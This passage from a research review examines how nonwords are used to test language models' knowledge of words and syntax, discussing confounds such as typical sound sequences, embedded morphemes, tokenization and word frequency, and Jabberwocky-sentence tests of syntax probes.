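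Two filters guarded against wrong labels. The first checked the real words against reference lists, because text collections contain strings like "https". It rejected 38,601 of 82,548 candidate words, or 47%. The second rejected nonwords whose spelling or pronunciation matched a word in the training text. It removed 2,012 candidates for the matched pairs and 3,244 for the inverted pairs because they sounded like real words. Without the pronunciation check, many "nonwords" in a test based on sound would have been respelled real words.

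In an inverted pair, the word comes from the bottom of the range of scores and the nonword from the top. The published examples show how large the difference can be:

| Type of pair | Word | Score | Nonword | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, word is one token | heart | −11.9 | pred | −12.0 |
| Matched, word is several tokens | foppish | −25.0 | cenfse | −25.0 |
| Inverted | gestalt | −39.9 | plation | −13.2 |
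| Inverted | kinetic | −37.5 | noment | −13.3 |

A model that relied on three-sound sequences alone would choose "plation" over "gestalt" every time.

### What the models chose

The researchers trained eight models, four on about 10 million words and four on about 100 million. At each size, one model took ordinary spelling as input and three took phonemes without spaces between words. The input to two of the phoneme models also marked features of speech such as pauses and rising intonation.

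All eight were BERT models, which predict a hidden token from the tokens on both sides. To score a string, the researchers hid each of its tokens in turn, recorded the log probability of the correct token, and added the results. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the word had the higher total.

| Training text | Input | Single-token words | Multi-token words | Inverted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
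| 10 million words | Spelling | 0.991 | 0.768 | 0.499 |
| 10 million words | Phonemes | 0.942 | 0.819 | 0.506 |
| 10 million words | Phonemes and pauses | 0.948 | 0.799 | 0.489 |
| 10 million words | Phonemes, pauses and intonation | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.479 |
| 100 million words | Spelling | 0.980 | 0.813 | 0.496 |
| 100 million words | Phonemes | 0.988 | 0.801 | 0.396 |
| 100 million words | Phonemes and pauses | 0.982 | 0.808 | 0.444 |
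| 100 million words | Phonemes, pauses and intonation | 0.979 | 0.807 | 0.421 |

The near-perfect results for single-token words are not very informative because, as Ku and Pierrehumbert point out, almost any model would give a high probability to a word that has its own token. The nonword usually has several tokens, and each one lowers its total probability.

On inverted pairs, the smaller models scored close to 50%, and the larger phoneme models scored clearly below it. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so the lowest score, 39.6%, is more than nine standard errors below chance. Ku and Pierrehumbert conclude that the scores reflect familiar sound sequences rather than knowledge of words, and that earlier results from such tests are partly an artifact.

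The experiment is strong evidence that sound sequences influence the scores. When the nonword had a much better sound sequence, accuracy was at least about 30 points lower than in the matched multi-token pairs. But the experiment doesn't show that the scores reflect sequences rather than word knowledge. In the matched multi-token pairs, the word and nonword had nearly identical three-sound scores, but the phoneme models chose the word about 80% of the time. Something other than three-sound sequences must have produced that result. The cause may have been a stored word or a familiar combination of tokens, the cue that complicated the token-shuffling experiment.

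A score of 50% on inverted pairs also doesn't necessarily mean that the models have no knowledge of the words. The three-sound strategy would score zero, so something else must have led the models to choose the word in 40% to 50% of the pairs. Ku and Pierrehumbert suggest that typical sounds can cancel out partial knowledge of a word. If so, a score near 50% would mean that the two influences are about equally strong.

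### Rare words against typical nonwords

Scores on the inverted pairs may underestimate how well the models distinguish words from nonwords, because the pairs compare unusual words with nonwords chosen to be as typical as possible. "Gestalt" is a German loanword that rarely occurs in conversation, children's speech or film subtitles, which make up much of the training text. "Noment" is one letter away from "moment", and "plation" ends like hundreds of English nouns.

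Ku and Pierrehumbert matched the number of sounds in each pair and selected words by their sound score, but they describe no control for word frequency. They deliberately left frequency out of the score by counting every dictionary word once. If words with unusual sounds are also rarer, as loanwords and technical terms often are, the inverted pairs contain more rare words than the matched pairs.

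Frequency matters because the more probable string isn't always the real word, even for a model that has learned every word in its training text. Suppose "gestalt" makes up one in 10 million words of that text. An accurate model would give it a log probability of −16.1. Suppose also that one word in 100 is new to the model, perhaps a name or a misspelling, and that new words follow the three-sound probabilities. For "plation", the model would add the log probability of meeting a new word to the score of its sounds:

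ln(0.01) + (−13.2) = −4.6 − 13.2 = −17.8

"Gestalt" would score slightly higher than "plation". But if "gestalt" made up only one in 100 million words, its log probability would be −18.4 and "plation" would score higher, even though the model had learned "gestalt" perfectly. The BERT scores aren't true probabilities, so these numbers don't predict the models' choices, but they show why a forced choice between a rare word and a very typical nonword is a poor test of whether the model has learned the word.

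The results at the larger scale suggest that frequency isn't the whole explanation. With ten times as much text, the models would have seen most rare words more often, yet the phoneme models did worse on inverted pairs. Ku and Pierrehumbert suggest that the larger models had learned the typical sound sequences more thoroughly. This is plausible, but the larger models also had about twelve times as many parameters and twice as many tokens in their vocabularies. The researchers trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between training runs.

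The number of tokens is another possible cause. Tokenizers build their tokens from frequent sequences, so a nonword with very typical sounds should often need fewer tokens than an unusual word. Fewer tokens usually mean a higher total. The researchers matched the pairs on sounds but not on tokens, so some of the nonwords' advantage may come from tokenization. A larger vocabulary could increase this advantage because it can hold more frequent sequences.

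A better test would hold word frequency and the number of tokens constant and vary only the difference in sound scores. If accuracy fell steadily as that difference grew, sound sequences would explain the low scores on inverted pairs. If accuracy stayed near 80%, those low scores would have come mostly from rare words or token counts.

The results also come from small models, and larger ones can do much better when asked directly. *Around the world in 60 words* (van Rijn, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a vocabulary test made of rare nouns and invented words, matched on the probabilities of their five-letter sequences. British participants got 86% of the English items right, while GPT-3, a model from 2020, got 98% right when asked whether each string was a real word.

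That test has its own cue, because van Rijn and colleagues avoided apparent typos by keeping the invented words that looked least like existing ones. GPT-3 could therefore have rejected strings that didn't resemble any word it had seen. The test also had only 60 English items, and none paired an unusual word with a highly typical nonword. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the failures on inverted pairs reflect a general limit of language models.

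### From probabilities to probes

Ku and Pierrehumbert leave training a probe on their models' hidden states to future work, so their results can't show whether a probe would also fail on inverted pairs. The hidden states might separate "gestalt" from "plation" even when the models assign "plation" a higher probability.

In a probing experiment, researchers should train the probe on matched pairs and use inverted pairs only for testing. A probe trained on inverted pairs could learn that typical sounds indicate a nonword and score very well without any knowledge of words. If a probe trained on matched pairs still chose the real words in the inverted pairs, it would have found something other than typical sound sequences. If it mostly chose the nonwords, it would probably have relied on those sequences, even though its training pairs were matched on average.

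Letter sequences could also affect the token-shuffled nonwords of Kaplan and colleagues. The letters within each token come from real text, so only the joins between tokens can produce unusual sequences. In "quickeum", the three-letter sequences "cke" and "keu" cross the join. "Cke" occurs in "ticket" and "chicken", but "keu" is very rare in English. In a real word such as "quickly", the sequences across the join always occur in at least that word.

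Llama2 processes text as tokens rather than letters, so it could detect the odd spelling only if it had learned how its tokens are spelled. It would more easily detect that the tokens rarely occur together. In the phoneme models, most tokens cover just two or three sounds, so a familiar token is also a familiar sound sequence. For a model with longer tokens, unusual letter sequences where tokens meet are probably a weaker cue than unfamiliar token pairs. A researcher could check this by comparing the three-letter scores of the words and the shuffled nonwords.

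## Real morphemes inside nonwords

"Plation" and "noment", two of the nonwords in the inverted pairs, have very typical sound sequences. They also end in "-ation" and "-ment", as "formation" and "payment" do. A model that favors these strings could be responding to the sounds, the suffixes, or both.

Morphemes can distort a test when only the words have familiar stems and endings. A probe can then succeed by detecting the endings, as it may have done with the ARC nonwords.

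The obvious remedy is to give the nonwords real endings too, as Wuggy often does as a side effect, but this turns some of them into possible words with debatable labels, such as "quickment" (compare "quickness"). Amenta, Foppolo and Badan (2025), in *The Role of Morphological Information in Processing Pseudo-words in Italian L2 Learners*, describe a dispute over such a label. An Italian schoolchild wrote "petaloso", meaning "with many petals", in an essay. The teacher marked it as an error but later asked the Accademia della Crusca, the authority on the Italian language, for an opinion. Its scholars replied that the word was well formed and understandable, and that whether it entered the language would depend on Italian speakers using it.

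### Familiar parts make nonwords harder to reject

Caramazza, Laudanna and Romani (1988) ran three lexical decision experiments in *Lexical access and inflectional morphology*, varying the morphemes in the nonwords. Participants found nonwords without morphemes easiest, those with some morphological structure harder, and those made up entirely of morphemes hardest. Within the last group, difficulty also depended on how the morphemes were related.

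Laudanna, Cermele and Caramazza (1997), in *Morpho-lexical Representations in Naming*, illustrate the types with Italian verbs:

| Nonword | Real stem | Real ending |
|---|---|---|
| dormevo | dorm-, "sleep" | -evo, a past-tense ending |
| donaca | don-, "donate" | None |
| dediva | None | -iva, a verb ending |
| decrelo | None | None |

Like "buyed" in English, "dormevo" has an ending from a different class of verbs. The 1988 experiments matched nonwords like "dormevo" and "decrelo" on the number of real words one letter away, so a general resemblance to words is unlikely to explain the difference. Laudanna and colleagues suggest that "dorm-" and "-evo" each match something in the reader's memory, and the reader rejects the string only after finding that the two don't combine. "Decrelo" matches nothing, so the reader can reject it sooner.

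The effect reverses when people read the strings aloud. Laudanna and colleagues had 21 Italian speakers pronounce 20 nonwords of each type, matched on length, similar words and letter-pair frequency. Participants took 582 milliseconds to respond to strings like "dormevo" and 607 to strings like "decrelo". Familiar morphemes therefore seem to make a nonword easier to pronounce but harder to reject, which suggests that they don't simply make it harder to process. The evidence from reading aloud is fairly weak, however, because the strictest test, which allows for variation among both people and strings, gave p = 0.07.

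Amenta and colleagues compared the effects of stems and suffixes in 51 native Italian speakers and 95 Dutch-speaking learners. They used 50 nonwords with only a real stem, such as "calzeccia" (from the word for "sock"), 50 with only a real suffix, such as "tencapabile" ("-able"), and 50 with both, such as "stelloso" ("with many stars"). Native speakers and advanced learners correctly rejected about 97% to 98% of the nonwords with one real morpheme, but made many more errors on those with both. For native speakers, the difference between suffix-only nonwords and nonwords with both was 3.05 in the statistical model. If that is on the usual log-odds scale, the odds of a correct rejection were about 21 times lower for nonwords with both (e^3.05).

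The effect of a single morpheme depended on experience. Beginners made more errors when a nonword contained a real stem than when it contained a real suffix. Native speakers rejected both types with equal accuracy but took longer to reject those with a real suffix.

These results make "stelloso" a useful test item, but the whole set would suit a probe poorly. It has 100 words and 150 nonwords, so always answering "nonword" would give 60% accuracy. Half of the words have suffixes, compared with two-thirds of the nonwords, so a suffix is a weak sign of a nonword. Among the strings without suffixes, the nonwords are also longer, averaging 7.4 letters against 6.4 for the words. Amenta and colleagues adjusted for length in their statistical analysis, but a probe could still use it to separate words from nonwords.

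### Suffixes at the end and at the beginning

Readers of English seem to recognize a suffix inside a nonword only when it comes last. In one lexical decision experiment, 47 British university students judged nonwords made from 64 stems and 16 suffixes, with the suffix at either the end or the beginning. For comparison, the researchers changed one letter of each suffix so that it was no longer a morpheme.

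| Nonword type | Example | Time to reject | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem and suffix | gasful | 782 ms | 11% |
| Stem and altered suffix | gasfil | 724 ms | 3% |
| Suffix and stem | fulgas | 667 ms | 1% |
| Altered suffix and stem | filgas | 675 ms | 1% |

People took 58 milliseconds longer to reject a nonword when it ended in a real suffix, but a suffix at the beginning made no significant difference. One possible reason is that strings like "fulgas" look so odd that people reject them on sight. A second experiment therefore added unusually spelled words such as "hyena" and "sphinx" to the list, so that odd spelling no longer reliably indicated a nonword. A suffix still slowed people by 46 milliseconds at the end, but by only one at the beginning. A third experiment reversed the morphemes of real words, turning "deafness" into "nessdeaf". People rejected these strings (636 milliseconds)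 about as quickly as versions with an altered suffix, such as "nelsdeaf" (641 milliseconds).

Familiar spelling may explain a little of this pattern. Suffixes are common letter sequences, so "gasful" has more frequent letter pairs than "gasfil". In the first two experiments, this difference in frequency was larger when the suffix came last (0.16 on a logarithmic scale) than when it came first (0.04). Still, suffixes had no effect when they came first, which suggests that position matters.

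When Kaplan and colleagues shuffled tokens, they kept each one in its usual position, so suffixes stayed where human readers recognize them. Shuffling without this rule would produce many strings like "fulgas", which people reject as easily as strings without a suffix.

Language models may not treat misplaced suffixes the way people do. A researcher could test this by comparing a probe's scores for "fulgas" and "filgas". If the tokenizer makes "gas" the last token of both, any difference in scores must come from the earlier part of the string. A similar difference between "gasful" and "gasfil" would be harder to interpret because their last tokens differ.

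### Morphemes and typical sounds

Suffixes contain common sound sequences, so a model or a person might favor "miskness" without recognizing "-ness" as a unit. *Phonotactic and Morphological Effects in the Acceptability of Pseudowords* separates the effect of sound patterns from the effect of recognizing word parts. Needle, Pierrehumbert and Hay generated 8,400 strings of four to seven sounds, including 1,200 designed to break the sound patterns of English. 1,440 English speakers rated how English-like the strings were on a five-point scale, with 24 people rating each string.

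After an initial analysis, the researchers noticed that strings rated higher than their sounds predicted often contained recognizable morphemes. They used software to find apparent suffixes and embedded English words, then added these to a statistical model that already included two-sound and three-sound scores, similar real words, and each rater's vocabulary. The table shows the estimated increase in rating compared with a string with no apparent morphemes.

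| Apparent structure | Example | Five sounds | Seven sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented stem and suffix | murph + al | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Real stem and suffix | kilo + th | 0.52 | 0.35 (not significant) |
| One English word and a remainder | push + el | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Two English words | bow + gush | 0.98 | 1.15 |

Morphemes raised ratings even after the analysis accounted for how typical the nonwords' sounds were. Matching words and nonwords on three-sound scores, as Ku and Pierrehumbert did, would not remove this cue.

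The sizes of the effects are less certain. The researchers hadn't planned the morpheme analysis, and they tested the idea on the same ratings that suggested it. Their software also made mistakes, such as missing the "-y" in "snuffy" and finding a suffix "-ul" in "erfletul". Such errors would normally make the measured effect smaller than the real one. A high rating also doesn't mean the rater thought the string was a word, since a person can find "bowgush" very English-like and still know it isn't one.

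The morphemes got into the strings by accident. The researchers had trained the generator only on 11,382 single-morpheme words, to avoid sound sequences that signal a boundary between morphemes. Yet among strings of five or more sounds without an apparent suffix, those that began or ended with an English word outnumbered those that didn't. Training on single-morpheme words is therefore not enough to keep morphemes out of nonwords, and anyone who needs morpheme-free nonwords has to check the output.

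### Nonwords with usable meanings

Even a string without an obvious morpheme can suggest a meaning. De Varda, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *Meaning Beyond Lexicality*, asked 200 English speakers to define 400 words and 400 pseudowords, collecting ten definitions of each. They then tested whether GPT-2, a 2019 language model, could match the definitions to the strings.

The researchers averaged GPT-2's final-layer hidden states to get one vector for each string and one for each definition. For every definition of a pseudoword, they ranked all 400 pseudowords by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the definition's vector. They did the same for the words. To prevent trivial matches, they deleted each string from its own definition and discarded definitions that still shared a token with the string.

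| Result | Chance | Pseudowords | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct string ranked first | 0.25% | 0.55% | 5.6% |
| Correct string in the top 10 | 2.5% | 4.1% | 21.7% |
| Correct string in the top 20 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 30.6% |

The effect for pseudowords is small but well supported. The researchers preregistered their plan after an exploratory analysis in which 17 of 18 language models gave a significant result. Definitions of the same pseudoword also resembled each other more than they resembled definitions of other pseudowords. This comparison doesn't use GPT-2's vectors for the pseudowords, so the agreement must have come from the people who wrote the definitions.

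Suffixes like "-ness" probably aren't the main cause, because the researchers tried to exclude strings with affixes longer than one letter. The filter seems to have missed some, since their examples include "groanfuls", which one participant defined as "a cry of pain", and "kittings", which another took to mean young cats. They also tested which of 41 tokens were associated with definitions closer to the string. Most of the informative tokens weren't morphemes, although one was "s", which people may have read as a plural ending. The results for individual tokens are tentative because, without a correction for repeated testing, about two of the 41 would appear significant by chance.

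These findings mean that probing studies can't assume nonwords have no meaning. The hidden states for "groanfuls" contain some information that matches what people think it means. A probe might accept it as a word for that reason and reject "splil", whose definitions were among the poorest matches. A researcher could check this by comparing the probe's scores for nonwords with how well their definitions match. If the two rise together, the probe may be responding partly to suggested meaning.

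People may get these meanings from cues that language models barely use. In the Italian experiment described earlier, participants chose, for example, whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer in meaning to "alcolismo" ("alcoholism"). The five models that Chen and colleagues tested matched individual participants' choices at most 58.8% of the time, while fastText, the program based on overlapping letter sequences, matched them 66.3% of the time.

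No method could have done much better than fastText, because the participants often disagreed with each other. Chen and colleagues measured the disagreement on each item with binary entropy, where p is the share of people who chose the option on the left:

H = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

H is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the group splits evenly. The average was 0.867, which corresponds to a split of about 71% to 29%. A program that always gave the majority's answer would therefore agree with individual participants at most about 71% of the time.

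The choice of items also favored fastText, because the experimenters had used it to pick the two pseudowords in each pair, one that it placed close to the target word and one that it didn't. In a second experiment, people saw one pseudoword and chose between two real words. GPT-4o reached 59.7% on this task with one of its two prompts, slightly above fastText's 58.1%. The models thus seem to have the most difficulty when they have to compare two unfamiliar strings.

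Chen and colleagues analyzed the models' answers and, for two reasoning models, the number of tokens generated before answering. They did not analyze the hidden states, which could contain a cue that doesn't affect the answer but that a probe might still find.

### Endings inside and outside token boundaries

Chen and colleagues suggest tokenization as one explanation for the gap, because a language model receives each string split into tokens in only one way. GPT-4o's tokenizer gives the suffix of "mesetta" its own token. It splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which isolates an Italian cue to meaning. But "silargloipe" has no obvious suffix, so the split may not have hidden any such cue.

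The French verbs "portons", "sortons" and "entrons" all end in "-ons", which marks the "we" form. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models misjudged "entrons" as unlike the other two. In "entrons", the ending is part of the token "rons". The study also found that models overestimated the similarity of items that shared a token but no meaningful part.

English words can have the same problem. Kaplan and colleagues give a split of "unhappiness" in which the suffix "-ness" lies inside the token "appiness". If a tokenizer cuts "quickness" into "quick" and "ness", the two words share a suffix but not a last token. A probe that reads the last token would start from different vectors for the two words, and any similarity due to "-ness" would have to come from what the model has learned about "appiness".

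Matching words and nonwords on suffixes doesn't match them on tokens. Suppose "-ness" ends 30% of both groups, but is a separate token in most of those nonwords and in few of those words. The token "ness" would then be a sign of a nonword. Researchers should record where each model's tokenizer splits the strings and balance the two groups on how often the ending is a separate token.

### A two-by-two design

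To measure how much a probe relies on morphemes, a researcher can vary the stem and the ending separately. Amenta and colleagues describe a 2015 English example with "clockage" (real stem and suffix), "foodle" (real stem only), "hettage" (real suffix only) and "cottle" (neither). French speakers with English as a second language were slower and less accurate when a nonword had a real stem or a real suffix, and did worst when it had both.

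The same design works for a probe. Each row of the table below includes an added real word with a similar structure. "Segment" ends like "shipment", but "seg" is not an English stem, and "cornea" begins with "corn" but has no suffix.

| Stem | Ending | Nonword | Similar word | What the nonword tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | quickment | shipment | Whether the probe tells existing combinations from possible ones |
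| Real | Invented | quickmunt | cornea | Whether a familiar stem is enough for acceptance |
| Invented | Real | miskment | segment | Whether a familiar ending is enough for acceptance |
| Invented | Invented | miskmunt | hyena | How often the probe accepts a string with no familiar part |

The choice of words matters as much as the choice of nonwords. Suppose every word, like "shipment", had a real stem and a real ending, while the nonwords were spread evenly over the four rows. A classifier that accepted only strings with a real stem and a real ending would get all the words and three-quarters of the nonwords right, for an accuracy of 87.5% on a balanced set. If each row instead has as many words as nonwords, a classifier that uses only the types of the two parts can do no better than 50%.

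To analyze the results, the researcher compares how often the probe accepts each type of nonword. Suppose the rates are as follows:

| | Real ending | Invented ending |
|---|---|---|
| Real stem | 40% | 10% |
| Invented stem | 16% | 4% |

A real ending raises acceptance by 30 points after a real stem but by only 12 after an invented one. Percentages near zero have little room to differ, so researchers should also compare log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale, the real ending adds 1.8 after a real stem and 1.5 after an invented one. The stem and the ending therefore contribute almost independently, and there is little sign that the probe also responds to their combination.

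If the probe accepted "miskment" nearly as often as "quickment", it would be relying mostly on endings. If it rejected both but accepted "shipment" and "segment", endings alone couldn't explain its success. It might still be using familiar token pairs, such as "ship" and "ment", and this design can't distinguish that from recognizing stored words.

The real suffix "ment" is probably a single token in many models, while the invented ending "munt" may be two, so a comparison between them could reflect the number of tokens instead of the suffix. One solution is to use a common token that isn't a suffix, such as the "eum" of "museum" in the earlier example. The researcher should keep all strings built on one stem together, in either the training or the test data. Endings such as "-ed" and "-s" are best kept separate from "-ment" and "-ness", because they also mark grammatical relations when a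 nonword appears in a sentence.

The doubtful labels are all in the row with two real parts. Combinations that break a rule, such as "buyed", are more clearly nonwords, but a probe could reject them for their grammar without knowing which words exist. Researchers can instead keep strings like "quickment" and ask a group of readers whether each is a word. They can then leave out the strings on which readers disagree, or replace the yes-or-no label with the share of readers who accept the string. If the probe's scores rise with that share among strings not in any dictionary, the probe is responding at least partly to how plausible each string is as a new word.

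## Nonwords in sentences that test syntax probes

Researchers also put nonwords into sentences to test probes that predict grammatical structure. The nonwords replace familiar words, whose meanings might let a probe find the right structure without any information about syntax.

### What a syntax probe predicts

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "I enjoyed your presentations very much", the links are I–enjoyed, enjoyed–presentations, presentations–your, enjoyed–much and much–very. The syntactic distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "I" is three links from "your", although only one word separates them in the sentence.

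Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019 to recover these distances from hidden states. For two words with hidden states h_i and h_j, the probe calculates

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training adjusts the matrix B to bring the predicted distances as close as possible to the true syntactic distances. Researchers then build a tree by connecting all the words with the links that have the smallest total predicted distance. When the trees are mostly right for new sentences, researchers often conclude that the model represents syntax.

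Word meaning can also reveal many of the syntactic links in a sentence. A probe could link "enjoyed" to "presentations" just because people enjoy presentations. Sometimes meaning is the only clue. In "she ate the pasta with the fork", "fork" depends on "ate", while in "she ate the pasta with the sauce", "sauce" depends on "pasta". The two sentences have the same parts of speech in the same order, so a probe that gets both right must be using information about forks and sauces.

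### Replacing the words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences full of nonwords, which they called Jabberwocky sentences after Lewis Carroll's poem. The nonwords came from the ARC database, which Kaplan and colleagues used for a different purpose four years later. Gaurav Kharkwal had filtered the ARC items for a 2014 doctoral thesis and checked by hand that they were plausible. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell wrote rules to add regular English endings, which produced 1,361 different forms. Some forms can play several grammatical roles (one ending in "-s" might be a plural noun or a verb), and counting each role separately gave 2,377.

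The test sentences came from the English Web Treebank, a collection of online text with a hand-marked dependency tree for every sentence. The researchers replaced a word with a random nonword whenever they had one with the same detailed grammatical label, such as "plural noun". Other words, such as "your", stayed. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell give this example:

| Position | Original | With nonwords | Depends on |
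|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | I | 2 |
| 2 | enjoyed | povicated | None (top of the tree) |
| 3 | your | your | 4 |
| 4 | presentations | briticists | 2 |
| 5 | very | very | 6 |
| 6 | much | much | 2 |

Both versions have the same tree, so the original annotation can serve as the answer key. A reader can also work out all five links without knowing what the nonwords mean, because "-ed" suggests a verb, and "your" and "-s" suggest a plural noun.

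The example doesn't quite fit the paper's description of the method. "Povicated" and "briticists" are too long to be ARC items, which have one syllable, and the paper doesn't list the past tense among its verb forms. The example may be only an illustration. If so, the real test sentences probably contained fewer clues than this one, with no suffixes like "-ist".

### How far the scores fell

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three language models from 2018 and 2019. They trained the probes on 9,444 ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions of 1,398 others. Besides the structural probe, they used a perceptron probe, which has the same formula but learns to produce the right tree instead of the right distances. They scored the perceptron probe by the percentage of links it got right, and the structural probe by the rank correlation between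 predicted and true distances, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

They compared the models with four baselines that have no information about how the words in a particular sentence combine:

- Path links each word to the next one. In the example above, it gets three of the five links right.
- Majority gives all sentences of the same length the same tree, built from the most common links in the training data.
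- The layer 0 baseline uses each model's vectors from before the first layer, which reflect only a single word and its position.
- The FastText baseline combines word vectors from fastText, the program based on letter sequences, with information about position.

With the perceptron probe, the nonwords lowered the three models' scores by an average of 15.4 percentage points. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT was 20.4 points ahead of FastText.

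The models did worse with the structural probe. Even on ordinary sentences, BERT led Majority by only 0.078 and RoBERTa led it by only 0.074. On the nonword versions, those leads shrank to 0.037 and 0.017. Majority ignores the words and scores the same on both versions, so the models' own scores fell by 0.041 and 0.057. GPT-2 scored 0.580 on the nonword versions, slightly below the 0.584 that Path gets by linking neighboring words.

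### Inflated before or deflated after

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, so scores on ordinary sentences may have overstated how much syntax the models represent. They note that the drop in scores on nonword sentences could reflect a weakness of the probes, and they don't claim that the models lack syntax.

The nonwords may also have made the second score too low. A model has rarely or never processed these strings, its tokenizer may cut them into odd pieces, and the probe saw nothing like the resulting hidden states in training. The method makes this worse because the researchers gave the probe only the first token's hidden state when a tokenizer split a word. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so if its tokenizer splits "briticists" into "brit" and "icists", the state for "brit" can't reflect the plural ending. BERT and RoBERTa use context from both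 sides and don't have this limitation. The same problem affects long ordinary words, but tokenizers split nonwords more often. GPT-2's limitation could help explain why it fell below Path, although the paper doesn't test this.

BERT's lead over FastText on the nonword sentences is weak evidence against the explanation that the probes detect only meaning. FastText can build a vector for a nonword from its letters, including an ending such as "-ed", so BERT's advantage probably comes largely from context. On the same sentences, GPT-2 beat every baseline with one probe and lost to the simplest baseline with the other. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on the probe and the scoring method, and isn't a direct measure of how much syntax the model encodes.

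Neither comparison isolates the effect of unfamiliar strings. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell write that researchers should also train the probes on nonword sentences to isolate it, but the two did not have enough nonwords to do this.

Kasai and Frank (2019), in *Jabberwocky Parsing*, had already run a similar experiment on a parser, a program that produces dependency trees. They replaced word vectors with zeros instead of inserting nonwords, but the parser still received each word's grammatical label. The table shows the percentage of words for which the parser found both the right link and the right relation type.

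| Training | Ordinary sentences | Content words blanked | All words blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 82.1 | 39.1 |
| 75% of content words blanked at random | 92.1 | 90.7 | 34.0 |
| 60% of all words blanked at random | 92.2 | 89.0 | 85.0 |
| Grammatical labels only | 85.4 | 85.4 | 85.4 |

Replacing the content words with blanks, which is closest to what Carroll did, lowered the ordinary parser's score by 10.2 points. Training with blanks recovered 8.6 of those points, with almost no loss on ordinary sentences. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the ordinary parser had not been trained on blanks, rather than because the sentences contained too little information.

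This is good evidence that unfamiliar input can cause a large drop by itself, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in BERT's scores had this cause. The parser received correct labels that included number and tense, while a probe has to get such information from the hidden states. A vector of zeros is also quite different from a strange string of tokens.

Kasai and Frank add that a drop in score is hard to interpret without knowing the highest achievable score. "She plimmed the misk with the flirp" could stand for the sentence about the fork or the one about the sauce. Even a perfect parser would have to guess which, so some loss is unavoidable.

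### Nonsense made of real words

Swapping in real words also disrupts meaning, but avoids unfamiliar strings. "I enjoyed your presentations very much" might become "I feared your spoons very much". In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) applied this method to the English Web Treebank and treebanks in four other languages. They replaced each content word with one that appears elsewhere in the treebank in the same grammatical context, so a verb that takes an object would replace another that does.

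Their probe also predicts the direction of each link. On the English sentences, its accuracy in choosing the word that each word depends on fell only slightly:

| Model | Original sentences | Nonsense sentences | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 74.2 | 70.4 | 3.8 |
| mGPT | 58.9 | 53.4 | 5.5 |
| RoBERTa | 70.9 | 67.3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-2 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 3.6 |

These drops are much smaller than the 15.4-point drop that nonwords caused in the perceptron probe's score. If familiar pairings such as "enjoyed" and "presentations" explained most of that drop, breaking them up with real words should have lowered scores by a similar amount. But the two studies used different probes and scores, and Arps and colleagues used smaller versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Real words also provide a cue that nonwords don't, because a model has already learned that "spoons" is a noun. Part of the larger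 drop could come from losing this information about word classes, which is arguably part of syntax.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that how predictable a word was made little difference to probe accuracy in BERT, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. This suggests that surprising words don't lower accuracy much if the model knows them. But the probes tended to link words that were close together, and their accuracy fell sharply when a few adverbs separated a subject from its verb. Replacing words with nonwords doesn't remove this shortcut, because the word order stays the same.

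These results make it likely that both explanations are partly right and that unfamiliar strings account for a substantial share of the 15.4 points. A direct test would run one probe on three versions of the same sentences: the original, one with real-word substitutes, and one with nonwords.

### Probe scores and grammatical choices

Even a probe that did equally well on nonword sentences might measure something the model doesn't use. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models with higher syntax probe scores are better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It tested 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only ordinary English words.

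The grammatical test, BLiMP, is a forced choice between two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. For example, "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" is correct, and the same sentence with "donates" isn't.

None of the three syntax probes significantly predicted overall accuracy. A 10-point increase in the structural probe's score was associated with only a 1.3-point increase in accuracy (p = 0.12). Among the 13 grammatical topics, the only significant relationship was for the agreement of words like "himself" with the nouns they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues are wary of that result because a control probe trained on word meaning also predicted accuracy on one of the topics, irregular word forms.

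Comparing whole models could miss a real relationship, since there were only 32 of them and their overall accuracies were fairly similar. The researchers therefore also looked at individual sentences in four difficult sets. For "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", they checked whether the probe linked "guests" to "donate", and whether the model preferred the correct sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. If each succeeded 60% of the time independently of the other, they would match in

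0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of cases. The probe's success on a sentence thus says little about whether the model will get the grammar right. Models might use syntactic information in a form that these probes don't capture, or choose the right sentence in some other way. In either case, a high probe score is weak evidence of grammatical ability, even if the probe doesn't depend on familiar words.

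### What newer models recover from nonwords

Behavioral tests give some evidence that models use structure in nonword sentences. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how models handle hierarchical grammars, like those of human languages, and artificial grammars based on linear word order. Models did better with the hierarchical grammars. This advantage shrank when the sentences used nonwords, but it remained across models.

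Newer models can also recover some of the meaning that nonwords are supposed to remove. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) replaced the content words of 150 passages with ARC nonwords but kept the endings and function words, so that "A boy walked into a store" becomes "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe". They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to translate the passages back into ordinary English.

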